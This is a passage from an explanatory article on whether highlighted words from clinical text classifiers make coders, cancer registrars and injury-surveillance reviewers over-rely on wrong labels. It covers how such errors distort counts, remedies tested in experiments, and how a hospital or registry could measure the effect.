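If participants in the Scandinavian trial did see colors, the trial measured only the combined effect of code suggestions and highlights. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of suggestions alone. CliniCoCo's simplified version was meant to show how coders performed with suggestions but no highlights. However, the full version also had other extra functions, and possibly a different classifier, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of highlights. In Kaohsiung, the system with highlights also used a different classifier.

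To isolate the effect of the highlights, researchers would need to keep the suggestions the same and turn the highlights on and off at random. They would also need correct codes from someone who had not seen the suggestions.

Such an experiment needs many wrong suggestions. The ten records in the CliniCoCo test would need around 50 codes in total if they were typical of their source. If the software suggested about that many and a fifth were wrong, each coder saw ten wrong suggestions, and the three coders with each version saw 30 between them. If coders accepted 12 of the 30 without highlights and 18 with them, over-reliance would rise from 40% to 60%, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if highlights had no effect. To detect it reliably, researchers would need roughly 100 decisions on wrong suggestions with highlights and 100 without, and more if a few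 coders made most of the decisions.

This number is realistic because the Kaohsiung coders probably saw thousands of wrong suggestions, and a second team could re-code a sample of those records. The discharge summaries that Beckh and colleagues used would also be suitable, because professional coders have already coded and marked them. Researchers could then compare different kinds of wrong suggestion. Highlights might help coders reject a code for a cancer that surgeons removed years ago, since the sentence that mentions the cancer often includes the date. They would be less useful when the reason to reject the code is in another part of the record.

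## What happens in cancer registries and disease surveillance?

The labels that coders and registrars save become statistics, such as the number of new breast cancers in a province or of children hurt at home. Whether highlights distort those statistics depends on which reports people still read and how they treat the labels on those reports.

Registries have good reasons to automate. The United States registers more than 1.9 million new cancers a year and still relies heavily on manual work, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* reports that research-ready data can take up to three years to become available.

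### Reports that registrars never see

The British Columbia Cancer Registry receives about 855,000 pathology reports a year. It first removes about 285,000 of them, including reports on people who live elsewhere. eMaRC, rule-based software from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, then flags about 127,000 of the remaining 570,000. Registrars review only the flagged reports, so they never see the other 443,000. Gondara and colleagues estimate that the rules miss under 1% of reportable reports.

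The registry's two language models then check the flagged reports and discard a report only if both reject it. In tests, the pair kept about 98% of the reportable reports and removed about 91% of the non-reportable ones. At the registry's volume, they would lose roughly 1,800 reportable reports a year and keep about 3,400 non-reportable ones. A registrar who reads the remaining reports can remove the 3,400 but can't restore the 1,800, because she never sees them.

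Each model also processes at most the first 512 tokens of a report. This is usually enough because the key information tends to come early, but a diagnosis in a late addendum could fall outside that limit, and then it could not be highlighted.

The 2024 article on this system doesn't mention highlights, but *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool marks the sentences that explain why it flagged a report. The paper illustrates the benefit with made-up numbers. For every 1,000 reportable reports, registrars used to read 1,400 reports at one minute each, which took 1,400 minutes. With the tool, they read 1,100 at 30 seconds each, which takes 550 minutes. Of the 850 minutes saved, 550 come from the assumption that marked sentences halve the reading time, and the paper gives no measurement to support it.

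The 2024 article reports that automation saved the registry 900 hours of manual work, but this doesn't settle the matter. If that is the figure for one year, it comes to about a minute and a half for each of the roughly 36,000 reports that the models remove, so registrars could have saved that much time without reading any faster.

The marked sentences may also show only the evidence for flagging a report. In a report on a basal cell carcinoma of the eyebrow, which the registry doesn't record, the tool might mark text containing "carcinoma" but not "eyebrow". A registrar who spends 30 seconds on the report and reads mainly the marked text could easily keep it by mistake.

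The registry also checks its models without relying on highlights. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an audit in which experts classify a random sample of reports without knowing how the software had classified them. The team calculated that 1,506 reports would be enough to show whether a model performs within two percentage points of the experts. An earlier model had kept 98% of reportable reports in testing, but the audit found that it kept only 85% in real use. Its accuracy on the other reports had fallen from 90% to 70%.

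The team blamed an overcomplicated design and training data with too many unusual non-reportable tumors. It then trained the current two models on a random sample, and they passed the audit. But the audit includes only reports that eMaRC flagged, so it can't detect cancers that the rules missed.

Another design sends people the reports that the model classifies with low confidence. Yoon, Peluso and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports*, tested this on 29,206 reports from six American state registries. Their model left 14.8% of the reports unlabelled, and 98.7% of its labels on the rest were correct. That would still leave around 320 wrong labels on reports that nobody reviews. Yoon and colleagues also warn that a model's wrong second opinions may distract human reviewers and make their work worse.

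### Injuries in Toronto, Bordeaux and Zurich

Injury surveillance raises similar problems. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, people used to read the notes from every emergency visit to find injuries for a national program, and the backlog had reached about three years. In *AI-Driven Injury Reporting in Pediatric Emergency Departments*, Singh, Celik and colleagues (2025) set a classifier to find 90% of the injury cases. People would read only 17% of the records and would never see the other 10% of injury cases. The article describes no highlighted words.

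The hospital's test data included 2,175 injury cases among 13,548 visits. At the published error rates, the classifier would flag about 1,960 of those cases and about 160 other visits. Without review, the count would be about 2,120, or 97% of the true number. Perfect reviewers would remove the 160 mistakes and leave 1,960, or only 90% of the true number. Review makes the individual records more reliable but the total less accurate, because it removes false positives without adding the missed cases.

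The missed cases may also be atypical. Singh and colleagues expect to retrain the classifier as new products, such as hoverboards and e-bikes, cause new kinds of injury. Until they retrain it, the classifier may miss these injuries, which are the most important ones for a surveillance program to detect.

Their estimate of the time saved, 358 hours a year, is also shaky. They used figures for 2019, when they say there were 37,037 injury cases in 77,677 visits, and assumed that people would read about 13,200 records. That is too few records to contain 90% of those cases.

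*Deep Learning Transformer Models for Building a Comprehensive and Real-time Trauma Observatory* (Chenais, Gil-Jardiné and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier developed for a planned national observatory in France. French emergency data record the main injury but not how it happened. The classifier sorts notes into eight categories, such as falls, traffic accidents and assaults. Sixteen people spent five months labeling notes from Bordeaux University Hospital for training and testing. In routine use, the classifier would label notes automatically in real time. The article doesn't describe highlighting words or having anyone review the new labels.

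The best French model was 97% accurate, but it labeled ten notes as assaults when the patients had punched an object or themselves, which belongs under "intentional injury". The test included 112 intentional injuries and 498 assaults, so these ten errors alone would lower the count of intentional injuries by 9% and raise the count of assaults by 2%. A reviewer might not notice these errors, because a highlight on "punch" would look convincing for either label.

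The human annotators also confused assault and self-harm. An expert checked 18 notes that they had labeled "assault" and the model had not. The model was right about 11 of them, and eight of those 11 described self-harm. The check covered only notes on which the model and the annotators disagreed, so any self-harm note that both labeled "assault" would have counted as correct.

A Swiss study comes closer to using highlights. In *AI powered patient records analysis for injury surveillance in children and adolescents*, Feer, Saaro and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find and label the words that show, for example, where a child got hurt. The researchers annotated 2,000 notes by hand, and the model then processed all 30,876 injury cases from a children's hospital in Zurich. Software could easily highlight those words on a screen, but nobody in the study used highlights to review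 labels.

According to the hand-labeled notes, 13% of the injuries happened at home, but the model estimated 3%. For sports areas, the figures were 7% and 1%. Feer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including an unrepresentative sample and too few training examples. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in home injuries, because the hand-labeled notes were a random sample and the standard deviation for that figure was less than one percentage point.

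The correlation of 0.948 between the two sets of estimates, which Feer and colleagues find encouraging, is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the labels from most to least common. Falls can remain the most common label even when three quarters of the home injuries are missing from the estimates.

### How over-reliance changes a count

Suppose a cancer registry receives 10,000 reports, each about a different patient, and 500 of them describe cancers that it must record. Its classifier finds 95% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 97% of the other reports (its specificity). It therefore flags 475 true cases and 285 false ones, and misses 25. Registrars review the 760 flagged reports and keep every true case. The final count then depends on how many false flags they reject:

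| False flags rejected | True cases counted | False cases counted | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| 90% | 475 | 28.5 | about 504 |
| 60% | 475 | 114 | 589 |
| 0% | 475 | 285 | 760 |

If registrars reject 90% of the false flags, the count is almost perfect, but only because the 28 or 29 false cases they accept offset the 25 missed ones. If highlights make the false flags more convincing and the rejection rate drops to 60%, the count is 589, or 18% too high. The effect is large because true cases are rare. The classifier wrongly flags only 3% of the reports without a reportable cancer, but there are 9,500 such reports.

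The 25 missed cases stay missed in every row because registrars can't correct reports they don't see. A real registry might learn of some of them from its other sources, such as hospital and death records. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* cites a range of 64% to 97% for the share of cancers that pathology confirms.

Helpful highlights could make the total less accurate. If they raised the share of false positives that reviewers reject from 90% to 100%, the count would fall from 504 to 475, further from the true 500. Every counted case would be real, however, so a researcher studying individual patients would much prefer the 475. An accurate total is therefore poor evidence that reviewers catch the classifier's errors.

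Statisticians can correct a count if they know the error rates. Without any human review, the calculation is

true cases = (flagged reports − false-flag rate × all reports) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

In the example, this gives (760 − 0.03 × 10,000) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 500. Feer and colleagues used a more elaborate correction of this kind because counting a classifier's labels gives biased totals. Their 3% figure for home injuries includes the correction.

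Once registrars review the classifier's flags, the relevant error rates are those of the two combined. If registrars reject 90% of false flags, 0.3% of the reports without a reportable cancer are still counted. If they reject 60%, 1.2% are. A registry that added highlights to its screens but kept using the old rate of 0.3% would "correct" a count of 589 to 590. It would need to measure the rate again after changing the display.

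### Why shared errors don't average out

Errors in both directions partly cancel out in a large count, but if the same highlights lead every registrar to accept false flags, more data won't correct the overcount. With 100,000 reports and 5,000 true cases, the registrars who reject 60% of false flags would still count 5,890, or 18% too many.

The British Columbia models show how hard it is to avoid shared errors. Gondara and colleagues deliberately chose two models with different training and prepared the text differently for each. On reports from 2021, one model missed about 3% of the reportable ones and the other about 4%. If their errors had been unrelated, both models would have missed the same report about 0.1% of the time (0.03 × 0.04). The actual figure was about 2%, so many of the reports missed by one model were also missed by the other.

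A registrar is most useful as a check on the classifier when her mistakes differ from the classifier's. If she reads the whole report, she may miss a line when tired, but the classifier won't necessarily have missed the same one. If she reads mainly the highlighted words, she is much more likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

For the same reason, having several reports on the same patient may offer less protection than expected. *Learning from Lost Provenance* (2026) explains that registries record tumor details by patient or tumor rather than by report. The childhood cancer data had about 2.6 reports per patient. If a classifier misses 2% of reports at random, it would miss both reports for only one in 2,500 patients with two reports. But if both reports come from the same laboratory and use the same unusual wording, it may well miss both.

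Registries can share errors too. Gondara and colleagues report that almost all cancer registries in the United States use eMaRC. A gap in its rules could lower the count in many states at once, and comparing those states wouldn't reveal the error.

Wrong labels that registrars accept can also become training data. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) notes that registry staff categorize reports under tight deadlines, which can put errors into the data used to build classifiers. Gondara and colleagues (2025) point out that language models tolerate some wrong labels fairly well. That is less reassuring when the errors come from over-reliance, because those errors aren't random, and the next classifier could learn the previous one's mistakes as correct labels.

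### A new classifier or a new trend?

Suppose the registry in the example adds highlights in January, and its registrars go from rejecting 90% of false flags to rejecting 60%. The yearly count rises 17%, from 504 to 589, although there are no additional cancers. A year later, the registry installs a better classifier with a specificity of 99%. False flags fall from 285 to 95, registrars still reject 60% of them, and the count drops to 513. On a chart, cancer would appear to have risen and then fallen because of successful prevention.

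The failed model in British Columbia could have had a similar effect. Keeping only 85% of reportable reports would lose about 13,000 of the registry's 89,000 a year. Fewer cancers than that would probably be missing, since some patients have several reports, but the drop could still look like a real decline. The registry now spreads its audit over the year, checking about 125 reports a month, so that it can notice such a failure early.

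The same software can have different error rates on reports from different sources. The system in *Digital Registrar*, which extracts details such as tumor markers from pathology reports, was 92.0% accurate on internal reports and 77.5% accurate on outside ones. Part of the drop came from details that the outside reports didn't contain, and accuracy rose to 88.0% when those were excluded. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* also mentions differences between the Seattle and Kentucky registries that need further study. When a new laboratory starts sending reports, a change in the error rate alone could change the cancer count for its area.

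An epidemiologist who knows when a registry changed its classifier can run both versions on the same old reports and see how much their labels differ. This won't show how new highlights affected what registrars did with the labels. To measure that, the registry would have to ask people to review some of the reports again, with and without highlights.

### Practitioners and written explanations

In one recent evaluation, public health practitioners rated software that explained its output, though it produced forecasts rather than labels on reports. *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems* (Hu, Han and Liu, 2026) introduces EpiMap-LLM, a program that forecasts COVID-19 cases and influenza hospital admissions and tries to separate changes in disease from changes in reporting. The latest weekly figures are often too low because some reports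 arrive late, and a forecasting program can treat the shortfall as a real decline.

Twelve practitioners, including epidemiologists and hospital capacity managers, each looked at 30 past influenza situations. The researchers had chosen periods with obvious reporting problems, such as holiday delays. The practitioners saw forecasts from three programs without being told which was which, but only EpiMap-LLM's forecasts came with a two-sentence explanation. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

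| Program | Clarity | Confidence to act | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a standard statistical method | 2.15 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| ContiFormer, a neural network | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| EpiMap-LLM with explanations | 4.35 | 4.10 | 4.25 |

The explanations may well account for most of the difference, but EpiMap-LLM also made more accurate forecasts, and nobody rated it without the explanations. Hu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

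The ratings also can't show whether practitioners would have acted on a wrong forecast, because the evaluation didn't measure decisions. In a separate test, about 31% of EpiMap-LLM's warnings of a surge in admissions were false alarms, and it missed about 28% of the real surges. One sample explanation attributes a recent dip to disrupted reporting and suggests that the true trend is still upward. That explanation would sound just as reasonable if admissions really were falling.

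None of these registry, injury or forecasting studies measured whether highlighted terms change reviewers' decisions. Neither did the work on MAXi, the Tuscan classifier with underlined words, or the experiment that trained classifiers on passages marked by registry specialists. *DeepPhe-CR*, which describes software to help registrars fill in their forms, notes that research has focused on full automation and paid little attention to how such tools fit into registrars' work.

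The studies also didn't test drug-safety reviewers, who assess reports of suspected side effects and could make the same kind of error. If highlights led them to accept more false reports of a side effect, a safe drug could look dangerous.

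## What reduces over-reliance on highlighted reports?

Researchers have tested three ways to reduce over-reliance: making people think before they see the machine's answer, giving them explanations that are easy to check, and hiding answers that are likely to be wrong. Each helped in at least one experiment, and each has a drawback. None of these experiments used highlighted reports, so a registry that adopted any of the three would be going beyond the evidence. Two other ideas, highlighting the evidence against a label and having experts read some reports without highlights, are still largely proposals.

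### Deciding before seeing the label

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment, such as having a registrar label a report before she sees the model's label. If she writes down "negative" and the screen then shows "invasive breast cancer", she will notice the disagreement and have a reason to look again. If she sees the model's label first, she may only look for words that support it.

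Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an experiment with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavor, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw anything from the AI. The table shows which ingredient people picked when the AI was wrong:

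| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing step | 48% | 27% |

The forcing steps lowered over-reliance by 16 points, but workers still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them. For the full answer, which included both the ingredient and the substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

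Overall accuracy in picking the ingredient hardly changed (56% without a forcing step and 57% with one). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Workers apparently rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the same gains and losses would lower overall accuracy by two or three percentage points. This rough calculation suggests that forcing steps suit cases where labels are often wrong, or where accepting a wrong label does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

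The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best. The large dermatology experiment varied whether people saw the AI's answer first and found no significant effect on final accuracy.

People also tend to dislike being slowed down. Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among workers who said they enjoy demanding thinking. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant.

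A coder who had to enter every code before seeing any suggestions would save little time with the software. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing steps like this only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For example, a registry could ask registrars to classify rare tumor types before they see the classifier's suggestion, since classifiers tend to do worst on those types.

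### Explanations that are cheap to check

The idea that people accept labels because checking takes too much work comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They tested it in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people found it alone. In the main comparison, some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze.

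The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Tracing the path takes much less effort than solving a maze that large, but it saves hardly any effort in a small one. In the other experiments, over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when participants earned more for correct answers.

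The result may not carry over to reports, because mistakes are easier to see in highlighted paths than in highlighted words. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the mistake. If "carcinoma" is highlighted in a dark color, the word really is in the report, and the reader has to look elsewhere to learn that it doesn't support the label.

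Highlighting the whole sentence might make errors easier to see, closer to how they appear in the maze task. If the label is "invasive breast cancer" and the highlighted sentence is "No evidence of carcinoma", the reader can see the contradiction in the highlighted text. This would be easy to try, but it can't help when the reason to reject a label is in another part of the record or in a coding rule.

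Easy checking can also mislead users if the highlights are not faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence. If a classifier relied on a template phrase but the screen highlights a sentence about a tumor, a registrar can quickly check that sentence and learn nothing about the classifier's mistake.

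### Withholding doubtful labels

Withholding a wrong label prevents an expert from following it. Some registry classifiers already withhold low-confidence labels and leave those reports to people. Developers usually assume that an expert who gets no label will decide as she would without the software.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians. As in the team's earlier experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure, and the AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians had to choose treatments, and each judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The screen showed every prediction to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it hid the predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed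 a message that the model "defers to you".

The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had picked out as likely to mislead, of which about 10% were right:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without need | Left untreated despite need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

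Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its level without AI. Missed treatment remained significantly above its level without AI, by 11 points, but was no more common than when clinicians saw the misleading predictions.

The overall benefit is also less certain than the title suggests. Jabbour and colleagues tested each group against decisions made without AI, but they report no test of the difference between 50% and 55%, the comparison that matters to a hospital choosing between the two designs.

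Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a "no", even though they had to confirm before starting that a withheld prediction implied nothing either way. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the researchers did not test this difference, and the clinicians who had used the software were also older and more often physicians.

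The same misreading could easily happen with diagnosis codes. A coder who sees four suggested codes and a gap where a fifth might have been could conclude that four are enough. This mistake seems less likely when each report gets exactly one label, such as a tumor site, because the registrar has to enter something. Software for coders could require a yes or no for every withheld code, but this experiment did not test that remedy.

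Real software would also be worse at choosing what to hide. The researchers knew the right answers and used them to select 28 of the AI's 135 predictions. A hospital would have to use something like the confidence score. With a cut-off of 0.80, the misread biopsy report labeled "Invasive breast cancer, 0.81" would still appear with its label and with "carcinoma" darkly highlighted. Raising the cut-off would lower that risk, but it would also hide more correct labels and leave people more reports to read without the AI's help.

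### Marking the evidence against a label

A display that colors "no" as evidence against the label "malignant" shows the reader a reason to reject the label alongside the reason to accept it. The evidence that this reduces over-reliance is weak. In the experiments with beer and book reviews, a second color led to less over-reliance in a pilot study but was no better overall in the main one. For clinical reports, the second color is best regarded as a proposal.

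The second color also has a limit, because a faithful display colors "no" only if the classifier used it, as it did in the two-word report. If the classifier labeled the biopsy report "invasive breast cancer" because it ignored "no", the word's score is close to zero and both designs leave it blank, even though this is when the expert most needs the second color.

To mark "no" there too, the software would need separate rules that look for negation in the text. These marks would help people read the report but wouldn't show how the classifier works, so the screen should distinguish them from the heatmap. They could also add clutter, because negation is so common in clinical notes. Marking only negations attached to a highlighted word would limit this. Sun describes explanations that score pairs of words or phrases, because scores for single words can't show how words act together. A display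 based on such pairs could connect "no" to "carcinoma" if the classifier had connected them.

### Reading some reports without marks

A hospital can have experts read a random sample of reports with no label and no highlights to find out how often their decisions on the other reports are wrong. This won't necessarily improve those decisions, but without knowing the error rate, the hospital can't tell whether any other remedy is working.

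In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that qualified experts should systematically check an AI system's output against established knowledge and real outcomes, and that these checks should replace explanations produced after the fact. This is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal. The British Columbia registry's blind audit is a working example of such checking.

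That audit measured the models. To measure over-reliance, a registry would compare the label a registrar saved while viewing highlights with the label a second expert chose from the plain text of the same report. In the invented registry of 10,000 reports, the classifier flagged 760, 285 of them falsely. A random sample of 200 flagged reports would contain about 75 false flags. If registrars had accepted 30 of those, the estimated over-reliance would be 40%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points.

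Missed cancers take much more reading to find by random sampling. The same classifier missed 25 cases among the 9,240 reports it did not flag, so an expert who read 1,000 of them at random would find two or three. A registry might do better to sample reports that are more likely to contain missed cases, such as those with scores just below the cut-off, though this would again overlook missed cases with very low scores.

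### Hurry, experience and confidence

Whether a remedy is enough may depend on working conditions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied some of these conditions with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

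With AI, the average estimate was closer to the truth. But in 38 of the 560 decisions made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that one kind of DNA test requires. That was more than the 29 decisions in which an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side.

The 7% could be too low or too high as a measure of over-reliance. It is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7% of its wrong answers. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and estimates of this kind vary a good deal, so some of the 38 experts' changes might have happened anyway.

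The countdown had mixed effects:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments that became wrong with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. They were larger with the countdown, but with only 19 cases in each column, that could easily be chance. The rise in reliance was statistically significant and is the best evidence here that time pressure matters. It should concern any registry that introduces highlights to halve reading time, because the shorter time may itself make registrars rely more on the label.

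More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The estimated difference between the most and least experienced groups was about 0.18 on the same scale from 0 to 1, but the least experienced group had only two participants. Experts who were confident working alone also relied on the AI a little less, while those who were confident working with it relied on it more. A registrar's confidence after seeing the AI's label is therefore weak evidence that she checked it.

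These are correlations, and relying less on the AI also means missing some of its good advice. Every AI-assisted decision was made with the AI's explanations on the screen, including marks on the cells it had detected, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations increased or reduced over-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues suggest testing forcing steps next.

### A test for a hospital or registry

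A hospital or registry could find out whether its own highlights increase over-reliance by giving its experts reports in four versions:

- the report alone
- the report and the classifier's label
- the report, the label and the real highlights
- the report, the label and the same number of highlights, in the same shades, on randomly chosen words

Suppose the classifier's wrong label appears in the readers' answers this often:

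| Version | Wrong label given |
|---|---|
| Report alone | 15% |
| Label only | 40% |
| Label and real highlights | 50% |
| Label and random highlights | 48% |

Seeing the label raised readers' error rate by 25 percentage points, and highlights raised it by another ten. Random highlights raised it nearly as much, so readers seem to have responded mainly to the presence of color. If random highlights had left the error rate at 40%, the choice of words would have been the problem. The test should also record how often readers reject correct labels and how long they take, because a display that reduces over-reliance by making readers doubt correct labels too is not an improvement.

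The test reports should come from the archive, so that no planted error enters a patient's record or the registry's database. Two experts who have not seen the classifier's labels should establish the correct labels. The planted errors should be real mistakes the classifier made, shown with the highlights it produced for them, because an invented label has no genuine highlights. Planting errors means including more of these mistakes than readers would normally see.

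The number of decisions on wrong labels that each version needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of over-reliance being compared. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the formula gives 384 and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. That is about four times the roughly 100 needed for a rise from 40% to 60%, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

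The number of reports depends on how many labels are wrong:

| Share of wrong labels | Reports needed per version |
|---|---|
| 15%, with no planted errors | 2,600 |
| 30% | 1,300 |
| 50% | 780 |

Planting more errors reduces the number of reports needed but makes the test less realistic. Readers who find that half the labels are wrong will soon stop trusting any of them, and over-reliance will look lower than it is in ordinary work. With 30% of labels wrong, twenty registrars could each read 260 reports, 65 in each of the four versions. At a minute per report, that would take each registrar a little over four hours.

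The formula assumes that all decisions are independent, but decisions made by the same person tend to be similar. If five registrars worked only with real highlights and another five only with labels, a couple of unusually trusting people could account for the whole difference between the groups. The required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong labels each person judges and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With 78 wrong labels per person and a ρ of just 0.05, the factor is 4.85, and the required number rises from 390 to about 1,900.

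If every registrar works with all four versions, most of this problem is avoided, because each person is compared with herself. She should see a given report only once, and different registrars should see it in different versions. The analysis can allow for differences between people and between reports, as Jabbour and colleagues did. They used simulations to choose a sample size large enough to detect a ten-point fall in accuracy. In their study, the 125 clinicians who saw every prediction each judged three patients with misleading predictions. This gave 375 judgements, close to the 390 here.

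A test of this size could probably detect the ten-point effect of real highlights in the example, but distinguishing 50% from 48% would take almost 10,000 decisions on wrong labels in each version. The comparison with random highlights can therefore detect only a large difference.

Coding departments face a different problem, because 260 discharge summaries at half an hour each would take each coder 130 hours. They could count each suggested code, rather than each summary, as a decision. If a typical summary has ten suggestions, three of them wrong, a coder would see 78 wrong suggestions after 26 summaries, or about 13 hours of work.
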